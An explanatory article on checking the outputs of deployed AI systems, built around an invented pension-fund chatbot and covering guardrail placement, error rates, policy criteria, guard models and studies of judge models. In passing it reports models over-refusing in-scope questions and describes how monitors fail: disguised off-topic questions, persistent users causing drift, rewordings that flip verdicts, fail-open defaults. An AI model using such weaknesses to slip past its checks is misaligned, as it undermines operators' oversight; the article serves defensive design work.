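# Checking the outputs of deployed AI systems: human reviewers and automated verifiers

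## What is a verifier, and where does it sit in a deployed AI system?

A verifier is a person or a program that checks whether the output of an AI system meets a stated requirement while the system is in use. Most of these systems run on foundation models, such as the language models behind chatbots, which are large models that developers train on broad data and then adapt to many tasks. Developers test a system before they release it, but the tests cover only the questions someone thought of, and the same model can give different answers to the same question. A verifier checks the answers that real users are about to receive, or the steps that lead to them.

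The requirements are of two kinds. A topic requirement specifies which subjects the system may and may not cover. A trustworthiness requirement concerns the quality or effect of an output, such as whether sources support it, or whether it is harmless, fair or respectful of privacy.

Take an invented pension fund whose chat assistant gives members 100,000 answers a day. The fund sets two topic requirements: the assistant deals with pensions only, and it gives no personal financial advice. It also sets two trustworthiness requirements: the fund's own documents must support every claim, and no answer may disclose another member's data. Suppose that 1% of the answers, or 1,000 a day, break at least one of the four. (Where explaining a rule ends and advising a member begins is a matter of wording, and not an easy one.)

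### One request, from question to answer

A member asks the invented assistant whether she can retire at 60 and how much pension she would lose. The system first searches the fund's documents for passages that look relevant and adds them to her question (retrieval-augmented generation). The model then writes its reasoning and a plan. Next, it issues a tool call, which instructs another program to look up her record and calculate the reduced pension. The model uses the result to write its answer. Everything the system produces or fetches between the question and the answer is intermediate output.

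Engineers can put a check before the model's work, during it or after it. *Swiss Cheese Model for AI Safety* (Shamsujjoha, Lu and colleagues, 2024) calls these three stages prompts, intermediate results and final results, and lists reasoning, plans, tools and knowledge bases as separate things to check. NVIDIA's NeMo Guardrails library uses a finer division, with five kinds of "rail" (NVIDIA, *Guardrail Types* and *Guardrails Configuration*). The table applies both divisions to the invented assistant.

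| Stage | What the check examines | What it could catch | NVIDIA's name |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | The member's question | A question about her mortgage | Input rail |
| During | The retrieved passages | A rulebook that is out of date | Retrieval rail |
| During | The conversation across several turns | A drift from explaining rules to giving advice | Dialog rail |
| During | The written reasoning and the plan | A plan to compare her pension with private investments | None by that name |
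| During | The tool call and its result | A lookup under the wrong member number | Execution rail |
| After | The draft answer | A retirement age that appears in no document | Output rail |

Input and output rails are the most common, according to NVIDIA, which is understandable since every system has a question and an answer. But a check on the answer alone cannot establish that the fund's documents support a claim unless it receives the documents too. It also comes too late to prevent anything a tool call has already done. A wrong lookup does little damage if the answer never reaches the member, but withholding the answer does not undo a tool call that has filed her retirement application. *From Governance Norms to Enforceable Controls* (2026) argues for checking before execution because some harms are irreversible once the action has run.

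The same paper warns against expecting too much of checks at any point. Filtering alone will not usually make an agent (a system that plans and acts through tools) safe if its designers gave it broad access and a vague task. For the invented fund, the best protection for other members' data is probably a lookup program that can open only the logged-in member's record, which leaves less for a verifier to catch.

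Where a check is attached also affects whether it runs. OpenAI's toolkit for building agents runs an output check only on the last agent in a workflow, but it runs checks attached to a tool before and after every call to that tool. If the invented assistant handed the member's question from a general agent to a calculation agent, an output check on the general agent would never run. Developers also choose whether the main agent waits for a check to finish before starting. OpenAI recommends a blocking check when starting the main agent would be too expensive or risky, and a parallel one when speed matters more. With a parallel check, the agent may have done some work before the check finishes.

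Checks on actions can be stricter than checks on text. *Robotics-Inspired Guardrails for Foundation Models in Socially Sensitive Domains* (2026) describes systems that compile safety rules into program code and test each planned action against it. According to the paper, these systems provide stronger guarantees than text screening. However, people must write precise specifications by hand, and the checks take computing time while the agent plans and acts.

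### Deciding, acting and monitoring

Lu, Zhu and colleagues (2023) at Data61, part of Australia's national science agency, CSIRO, describe the verifier as a component in its own right. Their paper, *Towards Responsible AI in the Era of ChatGPT*, presents a reference architecture, a template of components that engineers can adapt, for systems that run on foundation models. In the first version, of April 2023, the verifier checks or modifies the model's responses, or gives feedback that agrees or disagrees with them. In the July 2024 revision, retitled *A Reference Architecture for Designing Foundation Model based Systems*, it checks final or intermediate outputs against specified requirements, which may concern topic or trustworthiness.

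Under the 2023 wording, one component can both judge an answer and alter it. Separating the two jobs is clearer. The verifier judges the output, and its basic verdicts are a flag (the output breaks the requirement) and a pass (it does not). The guardrail acts on the verdict. With this separation, the invented fund could run its check for financial advice for a month and only record the flags, then start blocking once staff had read enough of the flags, without changing the check. Practitioners are not strict about the vocabulary. NVIDIA and OpenAI use "guardrail" for the test and the response together, and the thirteen guardrail actions that Shamsujjoha and colleagues list include "validate" and "evaluate" as well as "block" and "retry".

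A third component in the Data61 architecture, the continuous risk assessor, monitors the outcomes of the whole system against metrics from responsible-AI frameworks and standards. Lu and colleagues include effects on users and the broader ecosystem among those outcomes. In the invented fund, a verifier would test one answer about early retirement against the rulebook. The risk assessor would track whether complaints about wrong retirement dates were rising from month to month, which could happen even if nearly every answer passed its individual check.

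Lu and colleagues treat the verifier as optional. The system can answer automatically, which saves time and resources but lets inaccurate or irresponsible answers through, or a verifier can check each answer before the user receives it. They recommend the verifier where accuracy and trustworthiness are critical, and automatic answers with periodic checks where efficiency matters more. One system can do both, since their architecture includes a "mode switcher" that decides when to move from one to the other. The invented assistant might answer a question about office hours directly and send anything that includes a sum of money through a verifier.

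### Human, AI and hybrid verifiers

In a companion paper, Lu, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *A Taxonomy of Foundation Model Based Systems*, distinguish three kinds of verifier.

| Kind | Strengths, according to Lu and colleagues | Weaknesses, according to Lu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Human: an expert reviews answers before users see them | Can lead to more accurate and responsible answers | Slower, more expensive and more subjective or biased than an automated verifier |
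| AI: machine learning or another automated method identifies bad answers | Can make answers more accurate and responsible over time | Depends on the quality of its knowledge data; prone to error or bias if the data are incomplete or biased; may not be able to explain its decisions |
| Hybrid: a combination of the two | Can have advantages over either kind alone | More complex and resource-intensive to build and maintain |

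If human reviewers checked all 100,000 of the invented assistant's daily answers at one minute each, they would need about 1,670 hours a day, the work of some 208 people reading for eight hours without a break. The reference architecture also allows the user to act as verifier, which costs the operator nothing. But a member who asks the fund when she can retire is unlikely to notice if the date is wrong.

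The taxonomy's AI category is loose. Its only worked example is a blockchain smart contract, a program that enforces fixed rules and does not learn. It makes more sense to read "AI verifier" as "automated verifier", which can be anything from a simple search for account numbers to a second language model that reads the answer.

A language model can also check its own work. In *Agent Design Pattern Catalogue*, Liu, Lo and colleagues (2024) describe plan reviews by the agent itself, by a different agent or model, or by a person. Self-review is the simplest to set up, but a model that misread the fund's rulebook while planning could easily misread it again while checking.

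The table of strengths and weaknesses is a set of informed opinions. To build the taxonomy, Lu and colleagues collected 810 papers that cite one well-known report on foundation models, kept 72 of them, and added insights from their own projects. They acknowledge that starting from a single report may have narrowed the search. They did not measure how often human or AI verifiers err, so the claim that human review makes answers more accurate is plausible but untested in their work.

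Lu and colleagues run a chatbot, built on OpenAI's GPT-4, that helps scientists assess the risks of their AI projects. The chatbot automatically refuses questions unrelated to responsible AI, and a human expert can review the quality of GPT-4's answers and edit them. Lu and colleagues evaluate their architecture by matching the chatbot's parts to components of the template, and they don't report how many mistakes the expert found.

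### What can follow a verdict

After a pass, the guardrail usually releases the answer. After a flag, it has more options.

- **Block.** The member receives a refusal or a standard message in place of the answer.
- **Rewrite.** The guardrail removes or changes the offending part, for instance another member's name. The new text needs a check of its own if a model wrote it.
- **Try again.** The model receives the reason for the flag and makes a new attempt. In *GuardianAgentBench* (2026), a test suite for agents, the check returns "pass", "block" or corrective feedback before each tool call runs. The feedback can be as specific as a note that a required parameter is missing, and a configurable limit caps the number of retries.
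- **Escalate.** The output goes to a stronger model or to a human reviewer. OpenAI supports this for tool calls: the run pauses until a person approves or rejects the call.
- **Log.** The system records the output and the verdict, whatever else it does. Shamsujjoha and colleagues would store the version of the model and the time as well, so that staff can later reconstruct what happened.

The reason for a flag can affect how the system should respond. In *OSGuard* (2026), a benchmark for agents that operate a computer, the checker labels a proposed action "allowed", "unrelated" or "unsafe". The last two labels correspond roughly to breaches of topic and trustworthiness requirements. If an action gets either label, the agent receives a short explanation and proposes another action from the same state. The invented assistant should politely refuse a question about mortgages, but if it gives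 an unsupported retirement age, it should try again with the right document.

Operators also need a rule for when the check breaks down and returns no verdict. In a separate guardrails library from OpenAI, the system by default continues as though the check had found nothing wrong. A stricter setting raises an error instead. OpenAI calls the default "fail-safe", but an operator guarding members' data would probably consider the stricter setting safer.

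Several checks in a row can cover one another's gaps. The Swiss cheese in Shamsujjoha and colleagues' title illustrates this idea, because the slices have holes in different places. They derived their design from 32 studies and left validating it in operation outside the paper's scope. The benefit of adding checks depends heavily on whether they miss different violations. Two checks that each miss 10% of violations would together miss 1% if their failures were independent, but still 10% if both failed on the same answers.

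### The four possible outcomes

A verifier can be wrong in two ways, and a single figure for accuracy hides the difference. Suppose that the verifier in the invented fund passes 10% of the violating answers and flags 2% of the acceptable ones. These rates are as invented as the fund. One day then looks like this:

| | Verifier flags | Verifier passes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Answer breaks a requirement** | 900 (correct flags) | 100 (misses) | 1,000 |
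| **Answer is acceptable** | 1,980 (false alarms) | 97,020 (correct passes) | 99,000 |
| **Total** | 2,880 | 97,120 | 100,000 |

The miss rate is the share of violating outputs that the verifier passes, here 100 out of 1,000, or 10%. The false-alarm rate is the share of acceptable outputs that it flags, here 1,980 out of 99,000, or 2%. Prevalence is the share of all outputs that break the requirement, here 1%.

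This verifier reaches the right verdict on 97.9% of answers. A program that passed every answer would be right on 99% but would catch no violations. Only 900 of the verifier's 2,880 flags, about 31%, point to a real violation, because wrongly flagging even a small share of the 99,000 acceptable answers produces many false flags. If prevalence fell to 0.1% and both error rates stayed the same, only about 4% of flags would point to a real violation.

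The operator can partly choose the two error rates. Many automated verifiers produce both a verdict and a score for confidence that the output breaks the requirement, and the operator sets the threshold above which an output is flagged. If the invented fund lowers its threshold from 0.5 to 0.3, the same verifier will generally miss fewer violations and raise more false alarms. The right threshold depends on how much harm each error does. Disclosing a member's data is much worse than needlessly blocking an answer, so the fund might choose a low threshold for privacy and a higher one for answers that stray from the subject of pensions.

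An operator can also set two thresholds. The invented fund could release answers that score below 0.2, block those above 0.9 and escalate the rest to a human reviewer. This works best when the verifier is well calibrated, meaning that its stated confidence closely matches how often it is right. About nine in ten of the answers that a well-calibrated verifier scores at 0.9 break the requirement. If only five in ten did, the fund would be blocking many sound answers without human review.

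## How is a requirement turned into something that can be checked?

Someone has to decide which answers break a requirement before the invented fund can measure its verifier's error rates. The wording "No personal financial advice" doesn't settle every case. If a member asks whether to retire at 60, the assistant could state the rule on early retirement, tell her that many members in her position wait until 65, or tell her to wait. The first answer is information and the third is advice. The second is arguable, and two verifiers who interpret the requirement differently will disagree about it however carefully they read the answer.

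To make a requirement checkable, someone starts from a principle, turns it into a rule for this system, identifies what in the output would show a breach, writes criteria with clear and borderline examples, and lists the permitted verdicts. The table shows these steps for two of the fund's requirements. All its rules and figures are invented.

| Step | No personal financial advice | The fund's documents support every claim |
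|---|---|---|
| Principle | Members should not make large decisions on a chatbot's word | Members should be able to rely on what the fund tells them |
| Rule | The assistant explains and calculates but does not recommend a choice | Every factual claim about the scheme must follow from a current fund document |
| Observable sign | A sentence that recommends or discourages an option for this member | A stated age, amount, deadline or condition, compared with the retrieved passage |
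| Clear pass | "At 60 your pension would be 22% lower than at 65." | "You can retire from 55", and the rulebook gives 55 |
| Clear flag | "I would wait until 65." | "You can retire from 55", and the rulebook gives 57 |
| Borderline | "Many members in your position wait until 65." Flag, because it steers her | "You can retire from 55", and the rulebook adds "with your employer's consent". Flag, because the answer drops a condition |
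| Cannot be decided | The answer is "Yes, that's right", and the verifier did not receive the question | The passage is missing, or two current documents conflict |

Most of the loss of meaning happens when a rule is turned into an observable sign. A search for "I recommend" would be easy to run and consistent, but it would miss the sentence about what many members do. *From Governance Norms to Enforceable Controls* recommends evaluating, among other things, whether a control preserves the original objective or narrows it into a misleading shortcut. It is just as easy to make a check too strict. The 22% in the table comes from the calculation tool and appears in no document, so a verifier that applied the rule on sources literally would flag every personal calculation. The criteria need to include tool results as support.

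Online platforms have long had to turn requirements into rules that human moderators can apply. According to *CoPE* (2025), which presents a small model for labelling content, platforms generally intend their policies for frontline reviewers to be "black and white codes" that leave little to personal judgement. The policies grow as their writers add edge cases, and often include instructions on when to escalate. Much of this also applies to language models. *Policy-as-Prompt* (2025) contrasts a prompt that contains only the policy text with one that adds examples of violating and non-violating content.

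The verdict "cannot be decided" is easy to leave out, since software checks usually have two outcomes. Without it, a verifier that lacks the relevant passage has to guess, and staff can't tell whether a wrong verdict came from the missing passage or from bad judgement. The verdict should include a reason, such as "passage missing", so that the guardrail can fetch the passage instead of escalating the answer to a person. It also needs to be rare, because if the invented verifier returned it for 5% of answers and the guardrail escalated them all, reviewers would receive 5,000 answers a day.

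### Allowed subjects, forbidden subjects

The fund's "pensions only" requirement is a list of allowed subjects with one entry, while "no personal financial advice" is a list of forbidden subjects that permits everything else. An allowed list handles unforeseen questions better because it excludes them by default, but it produces false alarms on questions that only just fall within the allowed subjects. A forbidden list rarely blocks a legitimate question, but it misses any subject its authors forgot to include. For an assistant with a narrow job, it seems sensible to start with an allowed list and add a forbidden list for dangerous subjects within it.

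Lei, Gumma and colleagues (2025) did roughly that in *OffTopicEval*. They wrote instructions for 21 single-purpose assistants, each with a role, allowed and forbidden behaviours, a standard reply for out-of-scope questions, and examples of answers and refusals. They then measured how often language models followed these instructions. The results cover the models' own refusals rather than a separate verifier's verdicts, but the trade-off is the same. In English, Llama-3.3 70B accepted 99.6% of in-scope questions and refused 69.7% of plainly off-topic ones, but only 4.2% of off-topic questions disguised as in-scope. Mistral 24B refused 99.9% of the plainly off-topic questions and 76.4% of the disguised ones, but accepted only 73.1% of the in-scope questions. Newer models may do better. The researchers kept only in-scope questions that all three annotators agreed on, so the acceptance figures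 leave out borderline cases.

*A Flexible Large Language Models Guardrail Development Methodology* (Chua, Chan and Khoo, 2024) replaces lists with a check of whether the user's prompt is relevant to the system prompt, the operator's standing instructions to the model. One trained check can then serve many applications. But if the fund's system prompt says only "help members with their pensions", the check can only test relevance to that general instruction.

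Neither kind of list settles the following cases without further wording.

A member might ask about a related subject, such as how her pension will be taxed. She needs to know this to understand her pension. The fund could allow answers on related subjects as far as they explain its own pension. The check would then pass an answer about the tax deducted from her monthly payment and fail one about completing her tax return.

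An answer can be only partly on topic. Suppose another member asks what he would receive at 60 and whether he should use it to pay off his mortgage. If the verifier rejects the whole answer over one off-topic sentence, he loses the pension information he was entitled to. If it goes by what most of the answer is about, anyone can get an off-topic question answered by surrounding it with talk of pensions, much as Lei and colleagues did in their disguised questions. It is better to judge each part separately and let the guardrail remove the part about the mortgage.

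Conversations can drift, so the criteria should tell the verifier to judge the latest answer in light of the earlier turns. For example, a member asks about the early-retirement rule, then about the amounts, then what other people do, and finally, "So 65 is better for me?" The assistant replies, "Yes, it is." Read alone, the reply doesn't show what "it" refers to. *Safety Through Reasoning* (2025) describes a similar dataset of 1,080 conversations in nine domains, in which a model must decide at each user turn whether to respond or deflect. A user can sometimes cause drift just by persisting. In *Ask Me Anything* (2025), the developers of a children's chatbot told GPT-3.5 Turbo several times to keep to one subject, such as astronomy, but it still answered off-topic questions after repeated attempts. That model is now old, but the case shows why a test conversation needs more than one turn.

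### Five kinds of trustworthiness requirement

Checking **support by sources** requires deciding which unit of an answer must be supported. If every claim must be, one unsupported sentence out of ten is enough for a flag, so the criteria should exempt greetings and offers of further help, which need no source. The criteria must also distinguish support from truth, because an answer can follow last year's rulebook perfectly and still be wrong. The verifier can detect that error only if it has information about which edition is in force.

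**Harmful content** is hard to define because the term covers several things. *Lattice* (2026), which describes guardrails for conversational agents, includes the full instructions for one harmful-content check. They list eight grounds for a flag, followed by exceptions under the heading "Do NOT trigger when". One ground is explicit sexual language, which a verifier can detect in a single message. Another is a pattern of escalating requests, which a verifier needs the whole conversation to establish. A third is an inadequate response to a user in distress, which requires noticing what is missing. One exception covers playful or consensual conversations that maintain "respect and comfort for all parties", but a verifier can't tell from a transcript whether everyone is comfortable.

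Splitting such a list into separate criteria helps only if the verifier applies each one. Zhang, Peng and Loftin (2026) tested this in *Evaluating Criterion-Conditioned Behaviour of Large Language Models in Content Moderation*. They wrote one criterion for offensive wording, one for harmful intent and one for usable instructions, and asked four models to judge the same texts under each. "How do I kill a person and get away with it?" shows harmful intent but contains no instructions, so the correct verdicts differ, but Llama-3.1 70B flagged it under both. When the correct verdicts on intent and instructions differed, the models got both right in only 6% to 17% of cases on one dataset of real conversations with chatbots, and in 22% to 53% on three other datasets.

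In this experiment, another model, GPT-4.1, scored six features of each text, and fixed thresholds on those scores determined which label was treated as correct. Five people checked 200 examples. Their majority verdict matched that label in 84% of cases for intent and 98% for instructions, so bad labels are unlikely to explain the whole failure. For the invented fund, the obvious precaution is to include test answers that break only one requirement.

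Checking for **personal data** depends on who receives the answer as well as on detecting names and numbers. A date of birth is harmless in an answer to its owner but a breach in an answer to someone else, so the verifier needs the identity of the logged-in user. It also needs rules for details that identify someone without a name ("the colleague who left your office in May at 58"), and for data about a husband that his wife may see because it determines her survivor's pension.

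**Unfair treatment** is not covered by the fund's four requirements, but suppose the fund added a requirement that members get equally good answers whatever their sex or ethnic origin. A verifier can flag an insult or a stereotype in a single answer, but it can't tell from that answer alone whether a man would have received a fuller explanation. *COMPL-AI Framework* (Guldimann, Spiridonov and colleagues, 2024), a set of tests based on the EU AI Act, therefore measures fairness through comparisons. One benchmark measures how much a model's judgement of people's income depends on their sex, and another measures how similar its recommendations are for people with different protected characteristics.

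**Required format** is the easiest kind of requirement to check. If the fund wants every amount to carry a calculation date and a reference to the rulebook, a short program can check for both and will almost never have to return "cannot be decided". But a pass can be mistaken for more than it is, because a correctly formatted reference can point to the wrong paragraph.

### What a single output can and cannot show

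| Requirement | Is one answer enough? | What else the verifier needs |
|---|---|---|
| Format | Yes | Nothing |
| Topic | Usually | Earlier turns, if the conversation may have drifted |
| Harmful content | Often | Earlier turns; sometimes who is speaking to whom |
| Support by sources | No | The retrieved passages and the edition in force |
| Personal data | No | The logged-in member's identity |
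| Consistency | No | Several answers to the same question |
| Unfair treatment | No | Answers to matched questions from different groups |

For the last two rows, the number of outputs matters as well as their content. Suppose that the fund sends its assistant 1,000 pairs of questions, identical except for the member's sex, and 40 pairs receive materially different answers. If it also sends 1,000 pairs of fully identical questions and 30 receive materially different answers, the excess is only about ten pairs in a thousand, which could easily be chance. The fund would still need to check whether the worse answers go mostly to one sex. Comparisons by age need even more care, because members born before and after a rule change may have different retirement ages.

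In Singapore's 2025 AI assurance pilot, the firm Verify AI tested an insurer's public road-safety chatbot. The firm could see only the chatbot's final answers, and it reports in the case published by the AI Verify Foundation that it had to turn abstract concerns like hallucination into measurable behaviours. It generated questions automatically from the chatbot's main source, a public document of about 200 pages. It counted an answer as containing an invented fact if the answer's meaning did not match the source text, as judged by a language model whose reliability people checked. A wrong citation was a mismatch between two strings of text. An unjustified refusal was a refusal to answer any question from a set that the testers assumed to be valid. Inconsistency meant conflicting advice in reply to identical questions, and bias meant systematically favouring or neglecting certain regions or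 groups.

Many apparent errors in the accuracy scores turned out to be refusals, so it was worth measuring refusals separately. Invented facts were frequent but hard to confirm, because the testers could not see which passages the chatbot had retrieved.

This test ran in a staging environment, not live, with about 10,000 ordinary questions, 100,000 outside the source document and 50,000 hostile ones. The testers knew which passage each generated question came from and could repeat a question as often as they liked, whereas a live verifier handles a new question, usually only once. However, an operator can give a live verifier the retrieved passages, which Verify AI did not have.

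### Which requirements belong in a live check at all?

The layered translation method in *From Governance Norms to Enforceable Controls*, published in April 2026, addresses the choice directly. It starts from an objective in a standard or an internal policy and restates it as a record with seven fields. For the fund's rule on other members' data, the record might read as follows:

- **who acts:** the assistant
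- **action:** looks up a pension record
- **what the action affects:** members' data
- **condition:** the record number matches the login
- **decision:** allow or deny
- **evidence:** a log entry for each lookup
- **owner:** the data protection officer

An objective that leaves a field empty is not ready to become a check.

The next step is to decide whether the objective suits enforcement at run time. It does if harm must be prevented before it happens, a machine can observe the necessary facts, the rule is precise, little social or ethical judgement is involved, mistakes are hard to undo, and the outcome can be logged with a clear cause. The method then assigns the objective to one or more of four layers: governance (who decides and what exceptions exist), design, run-time checks, and later assurance such as audits. Ambiguous or high-impact decisions go to a person by default.

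The paper's example is an agent that buys goods for a company. "Only approved vendors may receive purchase orders" rates high, as does requiring human approval above €5,000. "Supplier ranking should remain fair, explainable, and contestable" rates low and is handled through design, periodic audits and human review of exceptions. By the same reasoning, the pension fund should check record numbers live and audit fairness monthly. Its rule on advice falls in the middle, because the answer is visible but judging it is not clear-cut. The method gives no weights or cut-off for such cases, and there is no test in the paper of whether two people using it would reach the same result.

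A requirement that fails these criteria still needs somewhere to go. Quériaux, Bachellery and colleagues (2026), in *VERA*, describe a dashboard at the bank BNP Paribas for staff who decide whether to deploy a language model. It collects evidence before deployment and does not check live answers. VERA takes over the eighteen technical requirements that Guldimann and colleagues derived from the EU AI Act, of which twelve have benchmark scores. It handles the other six in three ways:

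- Explainability and corrigibility (how easily people can correct or reverse an outcome) go to named human reviewers, who work through a queue with a written rubric.
- Environmental impact gets a measurement of the electricity that the evaluation itself consumes, for example 0.0169 kWh for one run on Llama 3.1 8B. This leaves out the energy used to train the model.
- The general description of the model, the summary of risks and the summary of evaluations go on forms, where staff declare the information and VERA ties it to the run.

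VERA labels the five requirements in the first and last groups as attestations, so that nobody mistakes a signed statement for a measurement. This is useful, but scores can mislead too. All four models in the paper scored 0.728 on privacy because that test scans synthetic bank documents and does not test the model. All four scored a perfect 1.000 on robustness because a simpler test replaced the proper one, a substitution that VERA marks. The accompanying user study examined how well ten people read the benchmark results, but not whether the rubric leads reviewers to sound or consistent verdicts.

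### Does rewording the policy change the verdict?

Rewording a policy can change a judge model's verdict even when the meaning stays the same. In *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?*, Weng, Feng and Xie (2026) gave judge models (general-purpose language models prompted with a written policy) records of what AI agents had done, and asked whether each was safe. They then rewrote the policy by rearranging sentences, substituting synonyms or moving exceptions into a section at the front. Three annotators confirmed that each rewrite preserved the meaning. Because verdicts can vary even when the prompt is identical, the researchers also repeated the original prompt and subtracted the rate at which verdicts changed from the rate they measured after rewriting.

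| Judge model | Background rate | Sentences rearranged | Synonyms | Exceptions moved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 6.8% | 1.3% | −0.6% | 2.7% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.7% | 3.5% | 1.1% | 6.4% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 5.0% | 1.2% | 0.6% | 9.1% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1.1% | 10.4% | 5.8% | 6.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6.3% | 0.0% | −1.5% | −0.8% |

The last three columns give the share of verdicts that changed beyond the background rate. Weng and colleagues report a maximum of 9.1%, but their results include the 10.4% for Gemini. Moving exceptions had the largest effect on three of the four smaller models. This is a problem because a careful editor would gather the exceptions into one place.

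Half of the cases from their main benchmark were deliberately ambiguous, which probably inflates the rates. On the unambiguous cases alone, the smaller models still changed 2.7% to 6.5% of verdicts beyond the background rate. The largest model, GPT-5.6 Sol, showed no such excess. Weng and colleagues still rate it "fragile", since 31% of its changed verdicts under equivalent wording came from clear cases. But it also changed 6.3% of verdicts when the wording stayed identical, so randomness could account for those changes. One large model is not enough to conclude that the problem disappears with scale. A good result on one policy also does not necessarily carry over to another. GPT-5.4-mini was the least affected of the smaller models under the first policy and the most affected under a second.

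Changing a policy's meaning has a much larger effect than rewording it. When the researchers replaced a strict policy with a lenient one that covered the same risks, between 32% and 71% of verdicts changed, almost all from unsafe to safe, so the models' verdicts do depend on what the policy says. The annotators confirmed that two wordings were equivalent by comparing their force, scope, exceptions, burden of proof, default verdict and implied threshold. The fund could use the same list when someone proposes to change "must not recommend" to "should avoid recommending", which alters the force.

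Adding definitions may help less than hoped. *Policy Over Purpose* (2026) examines how moderation systems treat slurs that the targeted communities have reclaimed. Explicit definitions changed the models' justifications more than their decisions, and no system reliably agreed with the communities' judgement. An explanation that quotes the fund's new definition of advice is therefore weak evidence that the definition affected the verdict.

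Some requirements are also harder for people to apply consistently, whatever the wording. In *PAM* (2025), human annotators agreed slightly less on a restriction on medical advice (0.58, where 1 is perfect agreement) than on a content limit for children under 13 (0.63). A ban on financial advice is likely to resemble the medical restriction.

When verifiers disagree, it helps to know which rule each one applied. *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (2026) reports an experiment in which models judged posts under the moderation policy of the social network Bluesky and cited the passages they relied on. The models cited only a small part of the policy, and when two of them reached different decisions, their citations differed substantially. If the fund's verifiers had to name the rule behind every flag, staff could see whether a disputed answer needs a second opinion or the policy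 needs to state which rule takes priority.

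## How does an automated verifier reach its verdict?

The invented fund could apply its written criteria with a few lines of code, a small model trained to recognise harmful text, a large model that reads the criteria, or a procedure that compares each claim with the rulebook. These methods use different information, so they can reach different verdicts on the same answer.

Suppose the invented assistant tells a member: "You can retire at 60. Your pension would be 22% lower than at 65, and you can take up to 30% of it as a lump sum." The answer is on topic, and its first two claims are correct because the rulebook allows retirement at 60 and the calculation tool returned 22%. But the rulebook limits the lump sum to 25%. It gives 30% only as the share of a dead member's pension that goes to a dependent child. The fund needs at least one verifier that flags the answer because of the lump sum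 figure.

### Rules and symbolic checks

The simplest verifier is a program that makes exact comparisons. It receives the answer or a proposed tool call, along with facts from other systems, such as the logged-in member's number. It might search the answer for anything that looks like a member number and check that each match is the logged-in member's. The same input always produces the same verdict, the program can report which rule failed, and the delay is usually too short to notice. But because the program compares only characters, it would miss another member's number spelled out in words.

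In *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety*, Hong, She and colleagues (2026) call such checks symbolic guardrails and distinguish six types. The table gives examples of these types for the invented fund.

| Type | Example |
|---|---|
| API validation | The record number in a lookup must match the login |
| Schema constraint | The model's output must be a valid tool call or a message to the member |
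| Temporal logic | No tool runs until the login has succeeded |
| Information flow | Other members' data never reach the model |
| User confirmation | The system files a retirement application only after the member presses a button |
| Response template | After filing, the system displays a fixed summary instead of one that the model wrote |

To find out how many requirements such checks can enforce, Hong and colleagues needed precise requirements, but these were rare. They reviewed 80 test suites for the security and safety of AI agents. Of these, 61% stated no such requirements at all, and another 24% stated only goals, such as refusing anything "unsafe", without defining the word. They analysed two of the few suites with verifiable rules: τ²-Bench, for customer service, and CAR-bench, for voice assistants in cars. They also included MedAgentBench, for assistants that work with medical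 records, and had language models write the rules for it.

Across the three suites, symbolic checks could enforce 93 of 126 requirements, or 74%. Simple checks were enough for 88 of the 93, and most of these just validate a tool call. Hong and colleagues then ran agents on the suites both with and without the checks, including the rules in the agents' prompts each time.

| Suite and model | Enforceable requirements | Tasks with a violation, no checks | Tasks completed, no checks | Tasks completed, with checks |
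|---|---|---|---|---|
| τ²-Bench, GPT-4o | 42 of 51 | 52% | 36% | 48% |
| τ²-Bench, GPT-5 | 42 of 51 | 20% | 68% | 70% |
| CAR-bench, GPT-5 | 17 of 18 | 21% | 59% | 72% |
| MedAgentBench, GPT-5 | 34 of 57 | 23% | 59% | 67% |

Violations fell to zero with the checks on, but this follows from the design, because the researchers counted only violations of rules that the checks block. The agents also completed at least as many tasks as before, which is more informative because people often object that guardrails stop agents from finishing their work. The gains on τ²-Bench were not statistically significant, and a different MedAgentBench set-up reached 64% without any checks, so it is safer to conclude that the checks did not reduce task completion than that they improved it. Hong and colleagues suggest, plausibly, that the gains arose because a blocked call returns an error message with the reason,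 so the agent can try something else.

The 74% is a share of requirements, not of mistakes or harm. The agents in the study do much of their work through tools, while the invented assistant mostly writes text, so code could probably enforce a smaller share of its requirements. For some tools in the study, the agent had to supply the customer number that the check compared with the ticket. The fund should instead take the number from the login, because a model that confuses two members could give the same wrong number to both the lookup and the check.

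Programs still could not enforce four groups of requirements: tone, unsupported information, prescribed sequences of steps, and anything that requires common sense. Rewriting a rule sometimes makes it enforceable. For example, one rule forbids an airline's agent from offering compensation unless the customer explicitly asks for it. Hong and colleagues suggest that a program could block the compensation tool until the customer's reply is exactly the word "compensation". This is precise, but the tool would stay blocked for a customer who asks for her money back.

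### Guard models

A guard model learns from labelled examples which text is acceptable. Current guard models largely follow the pattern set by *Llama Guard* (Inan, Upasani and colleagues, 2023). Researchers at Meta built it by further training Llama 2, a language model with 7 billion parameters, on about three quarters of a set of 13,997 prompts and responses that the company's in-house experts had labelled.

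Llama Guard's prompt contains a numbered list of forbidden categories with descriptions, an instruction to judge either the user or the assistant, the conversation, and the required output format. The model returns "safe" or "unsafe" and, if "unsafe", lists the violated categories. In the paper's example, a user asks how to buy a tiger in America and the assistant suggests stealing one from a zoo, so only the answer is unsafe. During training, Inan and colleagues sometimes removed the violated category from an example's list and changed the label to "safe", which taught the model to judge by the list in its prompt.

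A guard model yields a score as well as a verdict. Before a language model produces a word, it computes a raw score, z, for every word it could produce. If we compare only the two verdict words, the probability of a flag is:

P(flag) = exp(z_flag) / (exp(z_flag) + exp(z_pass))

Suppose the raw scores are z_flag = 1.2 for "unsafe" and z_pass = 2.0 for "safe". Then P(flag) = 3.32 / (3.32 + 7.39) = 0.31, so the verifier passes the answer at a threshold of 0.5 and flags it at a threshold of 0.3. For a given threshold t, the verdict depends only on the difference between the raw scores. The verifier flags the answer whenever z_flag − z_pass is at least ln(t / (1 − t)), which is 0 for a threshold of 0.5 and −0.85 for a threshold of 0.3. The formula does not guarantee that P(flag) is calibrated, so answers that score 0.31 may not be unsafe 31% of the time.

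Because the verdict is a single word, the verifier uses most of its computation to read the text, and the delay is short. *Runtime Verification of Multiple Natural Language Criteria for Agent Governance* (Pitis, Alamdari and colleagues, 2026) cites 11.6 milliseconds per conversation for DynaGuard-4B, a guard model that accepts custom rules. The conversations averaged about 1,300 tokens (words or parts of words).

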